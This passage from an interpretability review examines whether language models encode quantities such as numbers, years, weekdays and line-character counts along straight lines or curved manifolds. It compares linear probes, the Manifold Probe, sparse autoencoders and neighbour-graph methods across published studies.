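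These results weaken one argument for a universal code. Štefánik and colleagues found that eight models agreed perfectly on their 63 strongest frequencies, but models could agree on these just because they were trained on similar text. The probes and interventions are better evidence, since word counts alone can't explain how changing a digit's circular representation changes the answer.

### Which question each probe asked

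| Study | What it asked | Numbers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Can a weighted sum of activations give the logarithm? | 2 to 10 digits |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | How does the main direction of variation space numbers? | Groups around powers of ten |
| Cacioli | Do distances between activations follow ratios or differences? | 26 values, mostly round |
| Levy and Geva | Can each digit be read as an angle? | 1 to 2,000 |
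| Kadlčík and colleagues | Which integer best fits a mixture of waves? | 0 to 999 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Do a line and four circles carry what arithmetic needs? | 0 to 99 |

Most of these answers are compatible, because an activation is a sum that can include a rough size and several periodic codes. Each method is most sensitive to a different part of that sum. A periodic code places numbers on a circle, so it can't separate two numbers by more than the circle's diameter, while a size code separates them more the further apart they are. Size therefore dominates the distances and the first principal component when the numbers span a wide range. Scores that count only exact matches favour the periodic codes, because a size code with an error of 1% can't distinguish 375 from 378, even if it always gives the right magnitude.

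The two parts also suit different tasks. Addition needs exact digits, and the patching results show that addition relies mostly on the circles. A rough size is enough to judge which of two quantities is larger when they are far apart, and Llama's accuracy on Cacioli's comparisons did depend on the ratio. But the tasks don't divide neatly between the two parts. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 92% of the time if the hundreds digit differed and 94% if the units digit did, although numbers with different hundreds digits are much further apart.

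The studies conflict over the spacing of the size part. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 in GPT-J. Logarithmic spacing would be far from straight, because the numbers from 1 to 10 would take up half of the distance from 1 to 100. Cacioli found logarithmic spacing from 1 to 1,000 in Llama and Mistral. The conflict may come from the models or from the layers studied, since Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the output of the first layer and Cacioli at the upper half of the network. Fitting a linear, a logarithmic and a periodic part together, to every integer from 0 to 999 at every layer of one model, would show which of these differences matters.

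## Is a quantity encoded along a line or along a curve?

GPT-J encodes numbers along both a line and circles. As other quantities grow, the activation may also keep moving in one direction, or it may turn. A linear regression probe fits only a single direction. Researchers who have examined the shape directly have mostly found curves, even for quantities that a linear probe predicts almost perfectly.

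### Lines, curves, loops and surfaces

If we change only the year in a sentence and record the activation each time, the activations trace a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. If the path is a line, every step goes in the same direction. A curve changes direction, and it can either have two ends or close into a loop, as the path for months should, since January follows December. A quantity with two parts traces a surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface whose two dimensions are hue and lightness.

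The space that a quantity's encoding occupies can have more dimensions than the quantity itself. A year is a single number, so the path that encodes it is one-dimensional however much it bends. But only a straight path fits in a one-dimensional space. An arc spans two dimensions, a helix spans three, and a path with more complicated bends spans more.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write an activation as a sum over the features present in an input $x$:

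$$\Psi(x) = \sum_f \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $\rho_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present, and $v_f$ is a unit vector whose direction depends on the feature's value. The original linear representation hypothesis is the case where each $v_f$ is fixed. If $v_f$ can change direction, a sentence about zero degrees can be represented differently from one that doesn't mention temperature, because $\rho_f$ can be large while $v_f$ points in the direction that stands for zero degrees.

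If similar values have similar directions and no two values share a direction, the encoding provably has the same topology as the quantity. A quantity that ranges over an interval is therefore encoded along an open curve, and one that ranges over a circle is encoded along a loop. The proof doesn't determine how sharply the curve bends.

### A good fit doesn't prove a straight line

Take a quantity $z$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose a network encodes it on a half circle, as $(\cos \pi z, \sin \pi z)$. The vertical coordinate is the same for $z$ and $1-z$, so it's no help to a linear probe. The best linear probe uses only the horizontal one:

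$$\hat z = \frac12 - \frac{4}{\pi^2}\cos \pi z, \qquad R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

On a full circle, $(\cos 2\pi z, \sin 2\pi z)$, the best linear probe is

$$\hat z = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\sin 2\pi z, \qquad R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

| True $z$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, half circle | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.885 | 0.905 |
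| Reading, full circle | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.687 | 0.5 |

The half-circle probe compresses the ends of the scale, even though it gets the order perfectly right and its R² of 0.986 would normally be taken as proof of a linear encoding. The step from 0 to 0.1 moves the reading by only 0.02, while a step of the same size in the middle moves it by 0.13. A probe for extreme severity would therefore be least sensitive at the values it is meant to detect.

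The curve shows up in the linear probe's errors. Its readings are too high at 0, too low at 0.25, too high at 0.75 and too low at 1. Ridge regression's penalty also pulls extreme readings inwards, but that would make the reading at 0.25 too high as well. If the values go all the way around a circle, the linear probe reads 0, 0.5 and 1 all as 0.5. A circular probe would read every point correctly, except that it couldn't distinguish 0 from 1 because they are at the same place.

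### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to break a line

The most detailed study of a quantity encoded along a curve is about line breaks. Emails, source code and scanned books often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. But the prompt doesn't state the width, and the model receives only tokens, without their lengths in characters.

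The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, almost the same as for the half circle. The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three principal components, though capturing 95% of their variance took six.

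They also trained a classifier with a separate class for each count, and its typical error was 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to about the same error. So comparing the two probes' accuracy would hardly have revealed the curve.

A sparse dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, also represented the curve. Ten features responded to character count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. At most counts two features were active, and their relative strengths indicated the position. The sum of all ten features closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks. Because of this arrangement, called tiling, someone inspecting one feature at a time might see ten vague detectors and miss that together they form a scale.

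The curve also affects what Haiku writes. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

**Comparing the count with the width.** Each line-break token carries a similar curve for the width of the line it ends. The model has to compare the two, which it does with attention. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying the current activation by one matrix and the earlier activation by another, then taking the dot product of the results. For points at angles $a$ and $b$ on a circle, the dot product is

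$$\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a-b)$$

which is highest when the angles match. If counts from 0 to 150 lay on a half circle, each character would take up 1.2 degrees. A head that turned the count by 6 degrees first would then score highest when the width was 5 characters more than the count, whatever the width.

Haiku's attention heads twist the real curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the score peaks as the line fills up. A straight encoding wouldn't allow this, because the dot product would multiply count by width. A line with 100 of 150 characters would score 15,000, while a nearly full line with 45 of 50 would score only 2,250.

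One such head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions, on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are encoded along two nearly straight, almost perpendicular lines, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues think the model does something more complicated for words of several tokens.

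The project began with one-dimensional regression probes and made no progress with them. The researchers hadn't separated the character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only on line-break tokens. They found the right quantities through the dictionary features.

Chris Olah separates the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that each feature has one dimension and the claim that features combine by addition. The character count is a counterexample to the first claim but fits the second, because the heads build the curve by adding their outputs.

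### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
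| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |

The basic pattern holds up. In every model except GPT-2, three principal components captured at least 94% of the variance in the average activations. In the models with high probe scores, these averages formed smooth, ordered curves. The curve in Llama-3.1-8B went about four fifths of the way round its centre. Dictionary features in Llama and Gemma 2 again peaked at different positions along the line of text. The layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku, and T-Tech didn't test whether the models use the count.

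The linear probe's R² is a poor indicator of how well a model breaks lines. Gemma 3 models break lines about as well as Pythia 410M or better, but the probe on Gemma 3 4B reached an R² of only 0.49. The two Pythia models have nearly equal probe scores, but one predicts almost twice as many line breaks as the other. A low R² could mean that the model counts badly or that it encodes the count in a form that a linear probe can't recover well.

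### Brackets, indents, tables and magnitudes

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the activations for each value and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

| Quantity | Best score of a linear probe | Components for 90% of variance |
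|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets (0–10) | Accuracy 53–57% | 1 |
| Column of a table (0–8) | Accuracy 98–100% | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code (0–5) | Accuracy 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Row of a table (0–14) | Accuracy 75–82% | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen |
| Power of ten of a number in text (0–8) | R² 0.54–0.69 | 4–5, in no clear order |

Bassi and Tomar treat brackets and table columns as the clean cases and compare them to Haiku's curve for character count. But they measured the dimension of the space the averages occupy, not the dimension of the quantity. When one component explains over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line. Haiku's character count needed six components to explain 95%, so it would look messy by the same standard.

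Bracket depth is also a doubtful success. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activation for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. One outlier is enough to make a single component dominate, so that component may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them, rather than track depth. Some dictionary features did peak at particular depths, so the model probably represents some differences in depth too. The bracket probe was over 99% accurate on its training data, which suggests that it memorised much of what it learned.

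Their explanation is that quantities the model can read from a single token get simple encodings, while those that need information from elsewhere in the text get complicated ones. Bracket depth fits this explanation poorly, because the same closing bracket can be at depth 1 or depth 5. The result for magnitudes is more convincing. A linear probe could partly read them, but the averages followed no ordered path, and none of the top dictionary features rose or fell steadily with magnitude. The numbers came from ordinary web text, where what a number refers to varies along with its size, so this result doesn't rule out the ordered spacing that other researchers found with controlled sentences.

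Attention heads in Qwen3 4B rearranged the indentation averages far more than Gemma's did and kept them in order, much like the twisting in Haiku. Swapping the top three directions between tokens with different values sharply reduced the probes' accuracy for every quantity. Swapping random directions barely affected accuracy, except for magnitudes in Qwen. Bassi and Tomar didn't check whether the swaps changed the models' output.

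### Weekdays and months

A pattern in two dimensions might be one feature, or it might be two one-dimensional features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is latitude and longitude.
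- The feature is a mixture of separate groups of inputs, and $b$ is always zero in one of the groups. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that can't be split either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other. On a unit circle, for example, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a large group of points can't lie along one axis either.

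Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close they come. The scores depend on the inputs as well as the model. For example, latitude and longitude aren't independent in a list of real towns, because land isn't spread evenly over the globe.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping similar dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. GPT-2 had circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active and set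 the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems. Mistral solved 31 and 125, while GPT-2, which also has the circles, solved only 8 and 10.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation at the weekday or month to the point on the circle for a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day or month. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, and the answer depended on the point's angle. The model therefore uses the circle to determine which day or month to start from. The addition may happen elsewhere,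 since Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with its representation of ordinary numbers. It is also disputed whether points between two weekdays mean anything, because *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that steering along the ring barely changes the hour a model predicts.

The weekday circle is stronger evidence against one-dimensional features than the character count is. Haiku's curve for the character count could be described as ten features, each with its own direction, but a test designed to detect that kind of split finds none in the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues dispute only the claim that features are one-dimensional. A circle still lies in a flat plane and adds to the rest of the activation like any other feature. They found few other irreducible features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed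 them.

### Why encodings curve

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise for a model that has to tell 150 counts apart, because it separates the counts by angle and keeps their vectors similar in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. Putting all the counts on a line would require a vector for the largest count about 150 times as long as the one for the smallest, and transformers remove most differences in length when they rescale activations before each layer reads them.

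Neighbouring counts are farther apart on a curve that bends more. On a half circle of radius 1, neighbours among 150 counts are 0.02 apart. Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast raises the distance to about 0.11 but requires two more dimensions. The fast circle also brings some distant counts closer together. In Haiku, the similarity between two counts falls as the difference between them grows, then rises a little, then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

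**Computation.** Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. If a quantity is encoded along a half circle, a weighted sum can single out values in the middle, because the vertical coordinate is highest there. Along a line, the sum can only rise or fall with the quantity. Modell and colleagues make the more general argument that if the encoding has coordinates proportional to $1, z, z^2, \dots$, a weighted sum can compute any polynomial in $z$ up to the highest power included. A curve isn't strictly necessary, since a few neurons with thresholds can also build a peak from a line, but it makes the result available one step earlier.

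**Text statistics.** The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word associations also explain why some scales become loops. For month $t$ of the year, the embedding is

$$\left(a_1\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_1\sin\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ a_2\cos\frac{4\pi t}{12},\ a_2\sin\frac{4\pi t}{12},\ \dots\right)$$

and the $a$'s get smaller as the waves get faster. The first pair draws a circle, and the rest add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same argument gives an open curve.

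When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words also reflect that order. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order. The theory covers word embeddings, which don't change with context. In a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

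Text statistics can explain why GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months even though it can't use those circles for arithmetic. Haiku's curve for character count needs another explanation, because no word stands for being 42 characters into a line. The arguments about room and computation are more plausible for that curve.

The statistics may also affect the spacing along a curve. Modell and colleagues looked at how GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but the distances between them weren't proportional to the number of years separating them. The fit was much better (a correlation of 0.99) when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years from then until 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. The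 researchers chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so it needs testing on other models and centuries.

### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. One good counterexample, such as the weekday circle, refutes the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding that one feature is encoded along a curve doesn't rule out that others are encoded as directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and data.

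Bhalla and colleagues also describe an activation as a sum of points on curves and surfaces. They found curves for age and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually between the average activations for two values, the model's outputs changed smoothly. They use this description as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

Some encodings look nearly straight. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found digits, months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic" arranged by rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B, each set in its own subspace. Months, like numbers, can look like a line or a loop depending on the probe.

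A model can also use a straight part of a curved encoding. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but changing them along one direction was enough to change the answer. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two along nearly perpendicular directions:

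$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fixed directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ allow uneven spacing along them. Twelve neurons do much of the comparison. Some compare the numbers within a limited range, and others combine those results into an answer for the whole range.

Hindupur and colleagues show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary. They also kept the two numbers at least 10 apart, so the task never required the model to tell close numbers apart.

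Haiku's attention heads also compare two numbers, but they use the curve, probably because their task is different. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only the sign of their difference, which a weighted sum can provide. Haiku's heads have to detect when a count is just below a width, for any width, which requires a score that rises and then falls. When Haiku later computes whether the next word is longer than the space left, it also uses two nearly straight encodings.

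## How can a probe recover the shape of an encoding?

A regression probe finds the direction that best predicts a target chosen in advance. If the target is a year, the probe misses every other function of the year that a weighted sum of activations could predict, such as whether the year falls in the 1970s. If a network encodes a quantity $z$ as the half circle $(\cos \pi z, \sin \pi z)$, a linear probe for $z$ gives the vertical coordinate no weight, even though that coordinate makes the encoding curved.

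### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe learns the target along with the weights. It considers all smooth functions of the quantity and looks for the one that a linear probe predicts best. It builds these functions from a spline basis, which is a row of overlapping bumps $s_1(z), s_2(z), \dots$ along the scale:

$$f(z) = \beta_1 s_1(z) + \beta_2 s_2(z) + \dots$$

Given activations $h_n$ with known values $z_n$, the method chooses the heights $\beta$ of the bumps, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

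$$\sum_n \left(f(z_n) - w^\top h_n - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\, dz$$

The first two terms are ridge regression. The third penalises $f$ for changing slope quickly, because a function with hundreds of adjustable bumps could otherwise fit the noise in the training examples. The method also requires $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the best target would be a constant, which every probe predicts perfectly.

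It then looks for the most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, then for one uncorrelated with both, and so on. This doesn't require a trial-and-error search. For any given $f$, the best weights are those of a ridge regression, so $w$ drops out and the loss depends only on $\beta$. The solutions come from an eigenvalue problem:

$$\left(B^\top (I - A) B + \lambda_f S\right)\beta = \nu\, \tfrac{1}{N} B^\top B\, \beta$$

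The matrix $B$ has one row for each of the $N$ examples and one column per bump, so $B\beta$ lists the values of $f$. The matrix $A$ turns a list of targets into ridge predictions, so $(I-A)B\beta$ lists the prediction errors, and $S$ measures roughness. Each solution's $\nu$ is the loss of that function, so sorting by $\nu$ from lowest to highest ranks the functions from most to least readable. In practice, Modell picks separate penalties for each function, and so alternates between fitting $w$ to the current $f$ and fitting a smooth $f$ to the current predictions.

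The second stage places the curve in activation space by regressing the activations on the functions:

$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

Each $u_k$ is the direction in which activations move, on average, as $f_k$ rises. It can differ from the reading direction $w_k$.

On the half circle, with a small penalty, the first function is proportional to $\cos \pi z$ and the second to $\sin \pi z$ minus its mean. The second stage then returns the half circle, shifted so that its centre of mass is at zero. If each coordinate had noise with variance 0.04, the R² would be 0.93 for the first function and 0.70 for the second. The bend would still be easy to detect, but it could be read less accurately than the order.

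Modell proves that, given unlimited data, the method recovers the true curve if two conditions hold. The activation must be the sum of the quantity's own vector and a remainder, and the remainder must be statistically independent of the quantity. Real datasets seldom satisfy the second condition. For example, disco songs cluster in the 1970s, so if a model represents disco, the fitted curve will move towards that representation around 1975, even if the model stores no dates.

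### Release dates and American places

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. After filtering, one contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contained 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Half of each dataset served as a test set.

For release dates, the most readable function at every layer was almost the date itself, so ordinary regression on the date was already predicting nearly the best single target. But several other functions also had a positive R² on the test set. For places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Three functions of location stood out, and they need not match coordinates that people use.

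The functions are defined only up to a rotation, since any mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is equally valid. Modell therefore rotated them with Varimax, a standard technique for finding versions that are close to zero over most of the scale. The top five time functions became features that roughly separate the decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of the top 32 space functions became features concentrated on single states.

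These features are weaker evidence for decade and state labels than they seem. Varimax favours localised features, so it would produce local patches even from a set of smooth waves. If 32 patches covered 48 states, each would be about the size of a state or two. To show that the model has a feature for Ohio, a patch would therefore have to follow Ohio's borders, not just cover the area.

The smoothness penalty causes a similar problem. If a model had an unrelated direction for each year, every function of the year would be equally readable, and the penalty would rank the smoothest first, which is the year itself. Modell's test set contains new works but no new years, so it can't rule this out.

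Modell also used the fitted curve to change the model's answers. The test covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. For each work, Modell added $100\,\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of the title, for 70 target years and each of 32 layers, then measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's true release year. It became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20, perhaps because the activations at later tokens already contained the date. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. A factor of 100 pushes the activation far beyond the fitted curve, so this is stronger evidence that the directions matter than that the curve's shape is exactly right.

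The probe's training set has to be large compared with the number of activations, so Modell estimates that large current models might require tens of thousands of labelled examples. The fit for American places had about 8,700 training examples for 4,096 activations, or only about two per activation. When less data is available, Modell suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components.

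### A spline through averages

When a quantity takes only a few values, a simpler method is to average the activations for each value and draw a smooth curve through the averages. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, reduced the activations to 64 principal components, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a cubic spline exactly through every average, joining its ends for weekdays and months.

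The method relies on averaging the prompts for each value to remove everything except the quantity. This works if those prompts differ in other respects and there are enough of them. There were only 48 prompts for the 24 letters, or two per letter. Averaging two prompts leaves about 71% of the noise in a single prompt, and the spline turns that noise into bends because it has no smoothing. Ages had about ten prompts per value, so averaging leaves about 32% of the noise.

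A spline can pass through any set of points in any order, so fitting one isn't evidence that the model's encoding follows a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the fitted curve with distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, and found correlations of 0.999 for both letters and ages. But the correlation would be close to 1 even if the averages used to fit the curve were random points. In a space with many dimensions, the steps between random points are all about equally long, so the distance along any path through them is nearly proportional to the number of steps. Their interventions along the curves are a stronger test.

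### A grid of probes

Another approach is to train a classifier with a separate weight vector for each value on a grid, then study how the vectors are arranged. Yocum, Allen and colleagues call this linear field probing in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (2026). An ordinary linear probe has one weight vector, while a linear field probe has a vector $\psi(z)$ for every value $z$ and gives $z$ the score $\psi(z)^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation. Each activation therefore yields a function over the scale, which could be the model's belief about how likely each value is. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of $\psi$ determines which functions the network can represent linearly.

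Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. The researchers then trained a softmax classifier to identify which of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the distribution had. The classifier was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last.

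The weight vectors for neighbouring values were similar, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400, which suggests that the values are encoded on a scale. The weight vectors of a classifier for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons would have no such order. High accuracy alone would not be evidence of a scale, because a probe could also distinguish nine unrelated categories accurately.

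A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also became less accurate on pairs further up the scale. If the encoding were a straight line, the same direction would separate every pair, so this suggests that the encoding curves. But the test is only fair if the cut-off moves with the pair, because a probe that keeps its cut-off at 325 puts 400 and 450 on the same side even when the encoding is straight.

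The weight vectors don't show where the activations are. Sarfati and colleagues stress that how a model encodes a value differs from how a probe can read it. As with two classes, if the activations for each value are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal weight vector for a value with average activation $\mu$ is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The curve of weight vectors is therefore the activation curve stretched in directions with little noise and squeezed in directions with a lot. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six principal components captured only 82% of the variance in the probes' weights, but 95% of the variance in the average activations.

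Modell's additive picture fails in the example with random lists. Changing the mean traced one curve and changing the standard deviation traced another, but adding the two curves didn't reproduce the surface traced by changing both. A curve fitted to the mean alone would therefore depend on which standard deviations were in the data. Treating the mean and standard deviation as one two-part quantity, as Modell did with latitude and longitude, avoids this problem.

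### Neighbour graphs

The methods so far use the labels to fit the shape. Modell and colleagues instead linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured distance along the links. When they ranked GPT-2's activations for years by their distance from the activation for 1900, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true order. They didn't use the labels to make the links, so the order can't come from a probe that learned it.

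The method assumes that nearby activations represent similar values. This is rarely true of full activations, because most of the distance between two sentences' activations comes from the rest of what the sentences are about. Modell and colleagues first had to isolate the years with a sparse autoencoder, and they used a few principal components for colours and dates in a text-embedding model.

A single false link between distant parts of the curve can shorten many paths at once. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which makes the method hard to scale up. The risk is greatest for rippled curves, such as the one Haiku uses for character count.

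### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels and without choosing a quantity to look for. It represents each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, and its training limits how many can be active at once. That limit favours dividing a curve among local features. A compact set of features for the six dimensions of Haiku's character count would need most of its features active at nearly every count, while the ten local features need only two or three active at a time. Modell and colleagues had predicted this kind of division, and suggested that it explains much of "feature splitting", where what looks like one feature breaks up into several narrower ones.

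Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of features is active for every value, and together they span the space that the curve occupies.
- **Shattering.** Different features cover different stretches of the curve, with little overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many overlapping features are active, and no small group accounts for the curve.

Researchers first trained autoencoders on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four features per example. With fewer features, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they diluted them.

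The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. None of the types captured the curves compactly, because the reconstruction of a curve kept improving as features were added well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit, peaking every ten years.

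A single feature of this kind can't measure a quantity. A last-digit feature gives the same reading for 1964 and 1974. Even a feature with only one peak gives the same reading for two different values, one on each side of the peak. The information about the quantity is in the whole group of features, so a researcher has to find the group first.

Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping similar dictionary vectors, as Engels and colleagues did, works poorly, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping features by when they are active worked better. Their method estimates how strongly each pair of features is linked after allowing for all the others. It counts a strong tendency to exclude each other as a link too, since two features for different stretches of one curve are rarely active together. The comparison covered only nine features,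 three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. On a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Telling a line from a curve

A linear probe can even have a higher R² for an encoding that lies on a curve than for one that lies on a line. The table shows the R² for some ideal encodings without noise, with values spread evenly over the scale.

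| Encoding | R² of a linear probe for $z$ | Uncorrelated functions of $z$ that a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, even spacing | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, logarithmic spacing from 1 to 1,000 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 2 |
| Full circle | 0.61 | 2 |
| Ten values, each with an unrelated direction | 1 | 9 |

The number of readable functions is the better guide. On a straight line, however uneven its spacing, the activations change in only one way as the quantity changes, so no second, uncorrelated function is readable. That leads to the following procedure:

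1. Collect examples in which other properties vary independently of the quantity, as far as possible. Set aside some examples of every value, and also set aside every example of some values, such as every fifth year.
2. Fit a linear probe for $z$ and plot its average error on the held-out examples against the true value. If the errors change sign several times along the scale, the encoding is either bent or unevenly spaced.
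3. Fit the Manifold Probe and count the functions with a clearly positive R² on held-out examples. One function means a line, and two or more mean either a curve or a set of separate labels.
4. Score the same functions on the values left out of training. On a smooth curve, R² should fall only a little. With unrelated labels, it should fall to zero or below.
5. For a curve, compare the average activations at the two ends of the scale. If they are as close together as neighbouring values are, the curve is a loop.
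6. Repeat with shuffled labels, which should leave no readable functions, and with differently worded texts.

A second function can still come from a correlated property, as in the disco example. Rewording the texts won't remove the correlation, so the researcher has to balance the property across the scale or subtract what it predicts.

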